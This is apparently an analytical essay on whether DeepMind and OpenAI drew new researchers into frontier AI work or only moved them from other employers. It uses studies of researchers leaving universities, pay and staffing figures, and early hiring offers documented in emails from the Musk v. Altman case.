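However, Google Brain had spent about half a year in 2019 building a language model roughly eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key part of progress. About a year after GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, Microsoft had a model with 17 billion. At that pace, a rival would have matched GPT-3 by early 2021. Rivals didn't keep up that pace during the five months Gwern counted, but that is a short time in which to judge several large companies.

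In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one to the public, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. In 2020 he had expected them to be too set in their ways to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. He also predicted in 2022 that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this his most important wrong prediction. So he has underestimated how fast big companies can change course.

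Still, the rivals changed course after OpenAI had shown them that the approach worked. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing about the atomic bomb, as saying that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already some 50 percent of the way to it. If that is even roughly right, the rivals would probably have taken longer than the two years they took if they hadn't had OpenAI's example, though nobody can say how much longer.

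OpenAI may also have changed the work of researchers at Google who never changed employers. In notes he later added to the 2022 essay, Gwern wrote that ChatGPT's success led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to merge Google Brain with DeepMind and have DeepMind build a competitor. According to Gwern, this ended DeepMind's research on Gato, a single model meant to do many kinds of tasks.

### People, money or freedom

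Even if OpenAI made the difference, the people who worked there may not have been the reason. OpenAI's bet needed money, and Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* attributes the billions that OpenAI raised from Microsoft to its need for computing power. Perhaps any competent team with that much funding would have done as well.

Money and the right idea were evidently not enough to take the lead, which counts against this view. Google had more money than OpenAI but didn't build GPT-3. According to Gwern, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published the first modern paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows, but Baidu didn't turn the finding into a lead.

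But Google and Baidu differed from OpenAI in more than their staff. Gwern's 2020 explanation is mostly about circumstances, since he thought OpenAI could take a gamble that made no sense for a lab backed by Google, while his 2024 explanation is mostly about people with good judgement. If circumstances mattered most, other good researchers in the same position might have made the same bet, so OpenAI's existence would still have mattered but its particular recruits would have been replaceable. If the people mattered most, Google could have had GPT-3 by hiring them and leaving them alone, though it may not have been willing to.

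David Luan's career suggests that more than one employer could have made use of these researchers. He was about the thirtieth person OpenAI hired, and he later led Google's work on large language models and co-led Google Brain before starting his own company in 2022. His podcast interview was titled *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, which implies that Google could have made it.

Kaplan's case counts against the view that the group came entirely from other companies. He was a professor at Johns Hopkins University when he and his colleagues published OpenAI's paper on scaling laws in January 2020. If he would otherwise have stayed in academic research, OpenAI drew him into frontier work, and he is one of the five people to whom Gwern gives most credit. The group is so small that one or two such cases could change the conclusion from the labs moving existing researchers to the labs recruiting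 new ones.

Gwern's account may also be biased by hindsight, since he picked out OpenAI's researchers after their approach had succeeded. But he argued for scaling in 2020, when many researchers still dismissed it. The theory in his 2024 essay can also be tested. If a few people's judgement made OpenAI what it was, OpenAI should decline once most of them have gone, though perhaps slowly, since he thinks it takes little genius to follow a proven path.

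### Where the views part

All sides agree on much of the history but disagree on four points, at least some of which evidence could settle.

| Disputed point | The labs drew people in | The labs changed little | The labs moved people, and it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were academics leaving universities anyway? | Many would have stayed | Yes, to do similar work | Mostly yes |
| What were the recruits' real alternatives? | Often work outside frontier research | Similar work at Google or Facebook | Similar jobs, but different projects |
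| Could their old employers replace them? | Yes, often with newcomers | Only with people already in the field | Not the few who mattered most |
| Did gathering them change what they did? | Can be true or false | No | Yes |

The first point is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't settle the question. Even if professors were already leaving universities before the labs opened, some may have been going to companies that wanted better advertising or cheaper deliveries. For them, joining OpenAI instead would still have been a move into frontier research.

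Documented job offers are evidence about whether researchers would have done frontier work anyway, but they are a biased sample. Famous researchers are more likely both to have had good offers and to have left a record of them, so the documented cases probably make reshuffling look more common than it was.

The case that little changed is weakest on the third, because its proponents tend to ignore replacement hiring. They would have to show that Google left the vacated positions unfilled or filled them from other frontier teams. Economists have studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist leaves or dies, and their results are more directly relevant here than anything the labs have published.

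The fourth matters most to anyone who thinks OpenAI's main effect was to get GPT-3 built early. Direct evidence would come from a similar group, with similar money, inside a large company that let it try. Failing that, one can at least check whether the work moved with the people when labs lost their leading researchers or hired someone else's.

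## Were researchers leaving universities anyway?

Researchers were leaving universities before any of the three labs existed. In the United States, 48 percent of AI researchers already worked outside universities in 2001, nine years before DeepMind opened, and 68 percent did by 2019. When a young academic joined OpenAI in 2016, many of her colleagues had already left universities, which makes it harder to claim that she would otherwise have stayed.

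### Following people through their pay

Both percentages come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Earlier studies mostly relied on the affiliations that researchers print on their papers. People who join companies publish less, so they tend to disappear from those data when they move. The 2026 study avoided this problem by using payroll records.

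The economists took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. They then searched Census records for people with the same name living within 50 miles of the institution. If several people matched, they kept the one who, according to payroll records, had worked at that institution within two years of the paper. This matched 63 percent of author-paper pairs. The payroll records cover more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs in the country, so they could follow people who never published again.

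The study counts someone as an AI researcher if the field in which they published most was AI or one of six related subjects, including computer vision, data science and mathematical optimisation. This definition is much broader than frontier research. Universities, colleges and business schools count as academia, and all other employers, including Google, banks and hospitals, count as industry. Researchers over 45 who left universities tended to go into health care.

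The study by Akcigit and colleagues counts people as researchers from their first paper, so a doctoral student who publishes while on a university's payroll and then joins Google appears as a departure from academia. However, the study misses some students whose stipends don't show up in the records. It is a working paper and has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Before and after the labs opened

The economists also report how many researchers they found in each half-decade. The last column below works out industry's share from their counts.

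| Half-decade from | In industry | In universities | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 48% |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 53% |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 59% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 65% |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 65% |

Industry's share rose by about 11 percentage points between the first row and the third, before OpenAI opened in December 2015. About half of that rise came before DeepMind was founded. This timing is fairly clear, although the counts are rounded, anyone who moved between academia and industry within a half-decade appears in both columns, and the last row stops at 2021.

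Universities employed about three times as many AI researchers at the end of the period as at the start, and the whole group grew from 6,800 people to 34,000. So the supply of AI researchers, broadly defined, can grow a great deal over twenty years, even if hardly anyone in 2010 had the particular skills that DeepMind wanted. Some of the American growth may have left other countries with fewer researchers. In the economists' data, people born abroad accounted for well over half of the increase in industry, though we can't tell from birthplace where someone trained or would otherwise have worked.

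The rate at which people left universities also rose early. Among AI researchers under 40, it was 3.1 percent a year at the start of the period, 4.4 percent in 2010 and 6.6 percent in 2021, so it grew by roughly 4 percent a year both before and after 2010. The rate was unusually low in 2010 because the financial crisis had cut hiring sharply, which makes the earlier rise look slower than it was and the later one look faster. Older researchers seldom left, with a rate of about 1 percent even in 2021.

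Researchers began leaving universities before industry pay rose sharply. The best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, and most of that increase came in the 2010s. In universities, the top 1 percent went from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures exclude unexercised stock options, so the real gap was probably wider. The gap between industry and university pay grew fivefold in AI but only 75 percent across all the sciences, so something specific to AI was pushing pay up. Akcigit and colleagues point to the arrival of large image datasets, better graphics processors and AlexNet's success in 2012, after which Google, Microsoft and Facebook expanded their research teams.

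Professors left on a similar timetable. At a Stanford workshop, the economist Zhao Jin described the movement of American AI professors to companies as exponential since 2010 (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, *Measurement in AI Policy*, 2020). DeepMind opened that year, but it was a small London start-up and can't have had much effect on how many American professors left.

### The old giants, or Google?

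The study's account of where people went is less solid. It defines incumbents as companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves from universities to incumbents rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent after 2017, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that people went to large established companies rather than start-ups. They connect the change with the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which improved with more data and computing power. The large companies had plenty of both.

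However, some of the largest employers of AI researchers were young companies. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. By founding date, Google became an incumbent only in 2018, and Facebook was still too young to be one when the data ended in 2021. Microsoft, IBM and Apple would count as incumbents throughout. The paper doesn't explain how it classes Google or Facebook, and a company's age in official records may differ from its age since founding, for instance if it has reorganised or bought an older business.

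If the economists went by founding dates, Google's recruits switched from the younger and smaller employers to the incumbents in 2018, and part of the apparent surge towards incumbents is just relabelling. The rate for younger and smaller employers should have fallen when Google left that group. It stayed level, so the remaining employers, which would include Facebook and OpenAI, must have been taking more academics than before. On this reading, the data are quite consistent with new labs having pulled people out of universities.

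If Google and Facebook counted as incumbents all along, the surge after 2017 is real, and it went to large companies that had not given safety as a reason for starting. OpenAI, only a few years old and with far fewer than 1,000 staff, would belong to the group whose pull didn't increase. Its university recruits would look like a small part of a movement mainly to Google and similar companies, which would presumably have been glad to hire many of them.

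The overall rise in departures doesn't depend on this point, since the combined rate rose from about 5 percent a year to more than 6 percent. But the finding about incumbents doesn't show that the labs had little effect. Under either reading, it is also almost no evidence about DeepMind, because the records cover only jobs in the United States and most of DeepMind's people worked in London. Anthropic opened in the last year of the data.

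### Who left

The average departure rate is a poor guide to what a leading lab's recruits would otherwise have done, because the labs didn't hire average academics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) examines which researchers left universities for industry. About 8 percent of its sample did, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook were among the main destinations.

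They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, to estimate how various characteristics raise or lower the rate at which people leave universities. Working on deep learning had a coefficient of 0.568. Read in the usual way, that means deep-learning researchers left at about 1.8 times the rate of otherwise similar colleagues. When the analysis included all the other characteristics the team had measured, the coefficient fell to 0.177, or about 1.2 times the rate. So deep learning itself accounts for only a modest part of the difference, and the rest came from other characteristics that deep-learning researchers tended to share.

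The follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), covers some of those things. The people most likely to leave were young, highly cited and from leading institutions, and they went particularly to major technology companies. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, reports the study's finding that researchers about five years into their careers, with work among the most cited, were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years into their careers with average citations.

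That ratio compares people who differ in both age and reputation, so it is larger than a comparison on either alone. It also doesn't show how likely the young stars were to leave. If one in a thousand veterans left within a year, then one in ten young stars did, and the other nine stayed at a university.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists to examine whether companies were pursuing good researchers or good researchers were simply more restless. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. If the two groups were as alike as the comparison requires, the publication itself caused the increase,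 presumably by bringing its author to the firms' attention.

This is some of the better evidence for the reshuffling view. Conference papers are public, so Google and Microsoft could identify the same brilliant young deep-learning researchers as OpenAI, and other firms were very likely trying to hire them too. But the result covers moves to top firms regardless of the work the recruits did there.

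### What the universities lost

Researchers who moved from universities to industry did different work afterward. For moves between 2004 and 2018, Akcigit and colleagues compared these researchers with others who moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one with researchers who stayed put. The industry group included only people who remained in industry for the years that followed.

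Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their patents rose by about 530 percent, but only from an average of 0.06 a year to about 0.4, or one every two and a half years. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly double the original rate to eighteen times it.

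Papers and patents are poor measures of how much frontier work someone did. A researcher who helped train a large model at Google and published nothing would show a sharp drop in output, even though her contribution to the frontier had gone up. Publication records therefore can't settle how productive the labs' recruits were, because we would expect fewer papers whether the labs had brought them into frontier work or had only kept their existing frontier work secret.

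Students also lose teaching when professors leave. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that when AI professors left universities, students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin counted 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, with 149 professors taking jobs in industry and 62 starting companies. They then looked at 504 founders of AI start-ups who had graduated from 84 North American universities.

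Departures mattered when tenured professors left four to six years before a student graduated, often before the student had arrived. A fairly large increase in such departures, one standard deviation, was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer future founders and 20 percent less early funding, about $1.66 million. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures by professors without tenure. This pattern fits Gofman and Jin's explanation that students learned less AI from the people who remained, since a student who arrived before the professor left could still learn something from them.

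They tested several other explanations. If the best doctoral students were avoiding universities that had lost professors, those universities should have enrolled fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships, but they didn't. If the local economy were responsible, founders who stayed in the city should have suffered most, but those who moved away suffered more. Start-ups in other kinds of information technology were unaffected. This evidence is not experimental, and founders of start-ups are not the same people as researchers. Still, it is reasonable to suppose that a university that teaches less AI to future founders also teaches less to future researchers.

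That adds a loss to the accounting rule. When a lab hires a professor, it may gain a year of her research and lose some of what her students would have done five years later. If she would have left for Google anyway, the lab isn't responsible for that loss. The loss counts against the lab only when it drew someone in, so it reduces the gain from the recruits who seem to add the most.

### How much a trend can prove

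Some academics were leaving universities anyway, but too few to conclude that the labs' recruits would have left without the labs. If 6.6 percent of young academics leave each year, about 29 percent will have left after five years, and 71 percent will still be there. A typical young AI researcher would therefore probably have stayed.

A deep-learning researcher had roughly a 46 percent chance of leaving academia within five years. This estimate multiplies the yearly rate by 1.8, the ratio Jurowetzki and colleagues found before applying their full set of controls. It is only a rough guide because it combines two studies with different samples. The chance would have been higher still for highly cited deep-learning researchers from famous universities, whom the labs most wanted. The trend makes it unlikely that most of the labs' leading academic recruits would have spent the next decade in universities.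 It is much weaker evidence about the physicists, philosophers and less prominent computer scientists among the recruits.

Researchers didn't always either stay or leave for good. After 2017, 11.5 percent of AI academics held more than one job, up from 9.9 percent before, and the true share is probably higher because the payroll records miss consulting fees. Some people also came back, since about 30 percent of those who left for industry were no longer there within five years. If a professor joined OpenAI full-time but would otherwise have spent two days a week at Google, OpenAI partly drew them into frontier work and partly moved them from another employer.

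The labs may also have helped cause the trend. If OpenAI's offers forced Google to pay more, a Stanford professor who joined Google for the higher pay would be counted in the data as someone who was leaving anyway.

The labs can't have caused anything that happened before 2010, and DeepMind was a small company in another country until Google bought it in 2014. Top pay was already rising before OpenAI opened. The evidence after that is less clear. The increase in departures from 2017 follows the transformer paper, as Akcigit and colleagues note, but it also follows OpenAI's opening and the March 2016 victory of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, over the champion Lee Sedol, which drew worldwide attention to AI. The economists show that the surge coincided with the transformer, but not that the transformer caused it. Any of these events could have encouraged companies to hire and young researchers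 to leave.

OpenAI's academic recruits were a tiny fraction of the 20,000 AI researchers in American industry in the late 2010s, too few to have changed average pay. But the top 1 percent of those researchers was only 200 people, and a new employer that wanted thirty of them could easily have raised the pay all 200 could ask for. Pay did rise most steeply at the top, which is where I would expect a small lab's influence on the market to show up, if anywhere.

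Higher pay may also have attracted newcomers over a longer period. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that the prospect of high salaries has made doctoral programmes in computer science and mathematics extremely popular, despite stipends of about $40,000 a year. The head of computer science at the University of Chicago told the magazine that applications had risen by about 12 percent in a few years, and that he and his colleagues were under pressure to hire more faculty. Each extra student the department admits could become a new researcher. Any such effect is only partly due to the safety-motivated labs, since Google, Meta and others were also bidding for researchers.

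Comparing AI specialities the labs recruited from heavily with those they mostly ignored, before and after 2015, could help separate the labs' influence from everyone else's. If researchers in reinforcement learning, which DeepMind prized, began leaving universities much faster than those in data science, the labs would be the most likely reason. The comparison would be less informative for deep learning in general, because Google and Facebook wanted those researchers just as much.

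## Whom DeepMind hired and what Google's purchase changed

DeepMind is the hardest of the three labs to reconcile with the reshuffling view. When Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman started it in 2010, neither Google Brain nor FAIR existed, so nobody could have joined either of those labs instead. In a DeepMind (2019) post, Hassabis called AI in 2010 "a very unfashionable area".

One of Hassabis's investors seems to have agreed. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. By late 2012, Thiel had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found "too mainstream" a bizarre view for 2012. Thiel may have been thinking of machine learning generally, since Google Brain was by then a year old and AlexNet had just won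 the ImageNet contest. Either way, DeepMind had perhaps two or three years of little competition for recruits.

### The first recruits

DeepMind hired from University College London (UCL), where Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers, and from a few university groups abroad. Its *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) list the company's address as Russell Square, a short walk from UCL.

David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project, had been at Cambridge with Hassabis, and the two had started a video games company. In 2004 he returned to university for a doctorate at Alberta with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and helped develop some of the first programs to play Go at master level on a small board. According to his biography at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, he won a Royal Society research fellowship in 2011 and then became a lecturer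 at UCL. He advised DeepMind from the start but joined full-time only in 2013.

Silver's alternative to DeepMind is unusually clear because he spent those years at UCL. Without DeepMind he would very probably have stayed there and worked on reinforcement learning, which counts as frontier research if it produces methods that the most capable systems use. So the term *b* in the accounting rule is not zero for him. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he had been very keen to look at Go again. DeepMind changed what he could achieve more than it changed his subject, because it gave him the colleagues and computers to work on Go on a full-sized board.

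DeepMind hired Koray Kavukcuoglu from another company, NEC Labs America. According to CERN's *Kavukcuoglu, Koray*, he worked there as a researcher after a doctorate in LeCun's group at New York University, and went on to lead DeepMind's deep-learning team. Business Insider's *The 21 smartest AI scientists working at Google DeepMind* notes that he had also interned at Google in New York for three months in 2010. Since LeCun opened FAIR at the end of 2013, Kavukcuoglu would probably have been working there or at Google within a few years without DeepMind.

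Volodymyr Mnih and Alex Graves came from Hinton's group in Toronto, Mnih after his doctorate and Graves after a research post. Hinton and two other members of the group joined Google in 2013, and Google would very likely have had a use for Mnih and Graves too. Marc Bellemare came from Alberta, where he had helped turn a collection of Atari games into a standard test for learning programs. Large companies were then mainly hiring people who could improve image and speech recognition, so he and Silver had fewer obvious employers than the others.

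In December 2013, DeepMind showed a program that learned to play Atari games by watching the screen, and beat human players at some of them. It combined neural networks, which researchers were studying in Toronto and New York, with trial-and-error learning, which researchers were studying in Alberta. Someone else might have combined the two a little later, but this is the best early evidence that gathering these researchers in one place changed what they did. Hassabis wanted that effect. Mallaby describes him hoping to get the best AI developers onto a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, which meant hiring people already in the field.

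These five documented cases probably make moves between employers look more common than they were. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* puts the company's staff at around 75 in December 2013, and the other 70 or so included people whom fewer rivals were trying to hire.

### Selling the lab

Facebook and Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. The same timeline dates Facebook's failed approach to December 2012, which, if right, was a year before Facebook opened FAIR. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google was paying more than $500 million. Facebook had offered more, according to *Book review*, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power and because he disliked spending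 his time raising money.

The $500 million price comes to more than $6 million for each of DeepMind's 75 employees. Google was also buying software and a plan, but the price leaves little doubt that by January 2014 DeepMind's leading researchers could have worked for almost any large technology company. It is weaker evidence of what jobs they could have had if DeepMind had never existed, because they would not have made the Atari program, which had raised their value to employers.

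The founders wanted safeguards as well as money. Efrati reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Suleyman pressed Google hardest on this. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) record that the three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, resigned as directors along with Tallinn on 24 January 2014, two days before Efrati's report. The founders continued to run the lab.

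Mallaby describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board that Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to help start OpenAI. Musk was still bitter about losing the bid, so he might have helped start OpenAI even without the meeting. But if Hassabis was right, a safeguard meant to ensure that AI was handled carefully helped create another employer competing for the same researchers. DeepMind was soon making counter-offers to OpenAI's founding team.

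### What Google's money bought

DeepMind's British accounts show how much it spent on staff. The table's figures for 2016 to 2018 come from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2019), those for 2019 from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, those for 2022 and 2023 from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), and those for 2024 from the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

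| Year | Staff and related costs | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | 75 in December |
| 2016 | £105m | 350, or 500 to 600 |
| 2017 | £200m | 700 late in the year |
| 2018 | £400m | 838 on LinkedIn in 2019 |
| 2019 | £473m | |
| 2022 | £595m | |
| 2023 | £826m | |
| 2024 | £1,010m | |

The 2016 cost was already more than double that of 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 things to know about Google's AI research costs*. Sources conflict on the number of staff in 2016. Hassabis said in late 2017 that the company had doubled to 700 people in a year, which implies 350 at the end of 2016, but *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017) put the number between 500 and 600. The two sources may have counted different groups.

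These costs include travel, hardware and software as well as salaries, so dividing them by the number of staff overstates pay, but the change from year to year is still informative. If DeepMind went from 350 people to 700 during 2017, it had about 525 on average, and costs were about £380,000 per person. In 2018, with an average of perhaps 770 people, they were about £520,000 per person. Spending doubled, while the average number of staff rose by a little under half.

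The supply-and-demand model predicts roughly this fast a rise in costs per head when researchers are scarce, but the rise could also come from hiring more senior people or buying more computers. The number of staff also grew about ninefold in the four years after December 2013, which would have been hard to do with established AI researchers alone.

Google's money made this possible. Mallaby told Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) how effectively Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI, which the article attributes to DeepMind having a parent that "prints cash", as OpenAI and Anthropic do not. This makes it harder to judge what would have happened without DeepMind, because Google would still have had the cash and might have spent some of it on a larger Google Brain.

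The accounts are less useful after 2018 because, as FutureSearch points out, those for 2019 to 2024 give no average number of employees. Other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ DeepMind's staff and charge DeepMind for their time. Staff costs rose by 39 percent in 2023, the year Google combined Brain and DeepMind, but the increase could have come from new hires, higher pay or people Alphabet had moved from one budget to another.

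### Oxford, and having two jobs

In October 2014 DeepMind bought two young companies with roots at Oxford. Dark Blue Labs worked on getting computers to understand language, and Vision Factory on recognising objects in images. The price was undisclosed, but Global Venturing's *Oxford spin outs in deep thought* put it in the tens of millions of pounds.

The University of Oxford named ten DeepMind recruits. Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann of Dark Blue Labs joined full-time, as did Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg of Vision Factory. The professors among the founders, Phil Blunsom, Nando de Freitas and Andrew Zisserman, continued to spend part of their time at Oxford. DeepMind also recruited three doctoral students, Misha Denil, Nal Kalchbrenner and Ziyu Wang.

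Seven of the ten had already started companies, so DeepMind didn't hire them out of purely academic careers. Vision Factory had just built one of the winning systems in the 2014 ImageNet competition, the image-recognition contest that had made AlexNet famous. Google had bought the AlexNet team in much the same way a year earlier. If DeepMind hadn't bought these companies, another large firm very likely would have. The students were young deep-learning researchers from a leading university, a group that Jurowetzki and colleagues found especially likely to leave for industry.

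The professors are harder to classify. A record of moves has to count Zisserman as having either left Oxford or stayed, though he did some of both. Suppose a professor would produce 0.3 units of frontier work a year at a university and 1 unit at DeepMind, as in the earlier invented example. If he divides his time equally, he produces 0.65 units, so DeepMind's effect is 0.35, half of what it would be if he moved completely. Counting him as having left would double the estimated effect, and counting him as having stayed would reduce it to zero.

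Silver is an extreme case because, on one reading of his record, he never left academia. The Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS* lists him as both a professor at UCL and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that he had left to found his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Christ's College, Cambridge describes him as the company's chief executive and still a professor at UCL.

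Joint posts also limit the damage to teaching. Gofman and Jin found that students started fewer AI companies after professors left, but they counted partial departures along with full ones, and a professor who still supervises students presumably does less harm than one who has gone. Hassabis presented the arrangement as support for the university, according to ITPro's *Google snaps up two companies in artificial intelligence push*. Google also gave the two Oxford departments a seven-figure sum, and DeepMind promised student internships and joint lectures.

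DeepMind has kept funding universities. In 2023 it gave £14.4 million in academic donations and sponsorships, up from £9.9 million the year before. The 2023 total was less than 2 percent of its spending on staff, but even £1 million can pay for several doctoral students, some of whom will add to the supply of researchers. The effect of its internships is less clear, since they also help DeepMind find students to hire.

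### A few years earlier, or a different career

DeepMind drew in most of its first recruits in the sense that, without it, they would have spent 2011 and 2012 in universities or small industrial labs. But Google and Facebook were hiring from the same groups by 2013, so Mnih, Graves and Kavukcuoglu would probably have joined a large lab within two or three years anyway. Silver and Bellemare might have stayed in universities longer, because Google Brain was not built around reinforcement learning and Google would have had less reason to pursue it without DeepMind's results.

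Those few years could still matter if they changed what other people did. Hassabis, who was not a neutral judge, credited DeepMind's Atari work and AlphaGo, along with advances at other labs, with making AI "one of the most vibrant areas of scientific research" again. If he was even partly right, some of the newcomers DeepMind brought into the field went to work for its competitors.

The case that DeepMind moved existing researchers between employers is much stronger for those it hired after the sale. Anyone it hired in 2015 could have applied to Google Brain, FAIR or Microsoft, and was joining Google anyway. Geography is the main reason for doubt. Brain was based in California, and a researcher with a family in London or a chair at Oxford might have turned down a job there and stayed where she was. Hinton and LeCun kept university posts while working for Google and Facebook, but they were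 famous enough to set their own terms.

The later recruits matter more to the total because there were so many of them. At least 625 of the 700 people at DeepMind in late 2017 had joined after December 2013. A rough estimate can treat all 700 as researchers, which they were not, ignore what happened to the jobs they left, and count one person's yearly work at DeepMind as one unit. If the first 75 would otherwise have done no frontier work, they add 75 units a year, the most they can. If the other 625 would each have produced 0.9 units at a rival, they add about 63. But if a quarter of those 625 would have stayed in universities and produced 0.3 units each, the later group adds about 156, twice as much as the first 75. The size of DeepMind's effect therefore depends mostly on what a few hundred little-known people would otherwise have done in the years after the sale, and their alternatives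 are much harder to trace than Silver's.

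## Where OpenAI's early staff came from and what else they were offered

We mostly have to guess what DeepMind's first recruits would otherwise have done. For a few of OpenAI's, there are figures, because Musk's lawsuit against Altman and Brockman brought out emails the founders had exchanged while hiring. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these with others that OpenAI released in 2024. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the non-profit he helped them start, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

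### The plan and the first offers

On 25 May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He guessed that they could get "many of the top ~50" to work on it. Under his plan, a non-profit would own the technology, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. A month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people. The top 50 people would already have been working in the field, so Altman's first idea of OpenAI was a lab that would hire researchers away from other employers.

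By 22 November, Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, was sending out offer letters for OpenAI. He offered $175,000 a year and a 0.25 percent share in each group of start-ups that Y Combinator backed while the recruit worked at OpenAI. Musk told him that announcing $100 million in funding would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should say $1 billion. Musk later told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The $1 billion in pledges announced at OpenAI's launch was therefore partly a recruiting device.

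On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind was already cornering people at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI raised each founder's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. Altman's message is weak evidence of what DeepMind did, because he was passing on a rumour while asking to spend more.

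### Brockman's list

The most useful email is one that Brockman sent Musk on 21 February 2016. He was making the first full-time offers since the launch, wanted advice on pay, and listed what rivals were paying or had offered:

- DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year in total, and Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000.
- FAIR had offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, but only verbally.
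- Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch $800,000 a year, much of it in stock that he would receive over time.
- Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

Brockman also mentioned "the numbers they threw at Ilya" when Google tried to keep Sutskever. Ten years later, Sutskever confirmed in court that he had turned down a $6 million salary when he left Google for OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that followed the trial, describes the offer as $6 million a year to work for DeepMind, which Google owned by then. In either case, Sutskever would have been doing frontier research.

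OpenAI named nine founding members in December 2015. The table lists them, followed by the two other people on Brockman's list.

| Person | Last post | Known alternative | Was it frontier research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google | $6m a year from Google | Yes |
| John Schulman | Doctoral student, Berkeley | $250,000 a year from DeepMind | Yes |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Doctoral student, New York University | About $1.25m a year from FAIR | Yes |
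| Greg Brockman | Stripe | Starting his own AI company | Perhaps |
| Andrej Karpathy | Doctoral student, Stanford | No published offer | Probably |
| Durk Kingma | Doctoral student, Amsterdam | No published offer | Probably |
| Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata | Technology companies | No published offer | Unclear |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | Staying, on about $765,000 a year | Yes |
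| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | Staying, on $800,000 a year | Unclear |

Goodfellow joined OpenAI in March 2016. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" when Brockman wrote, but he doesn't appear in any of the four lists of new staff that OpenAI published over the next year. He apparently stayed where he was.

A record of job moves would count Schulman and Zaremba as university recruits, but each had a leading lab ready to hire him. Karpathy and Kingma were doing well-known work in deep learning at the time and very likely had similar choices.

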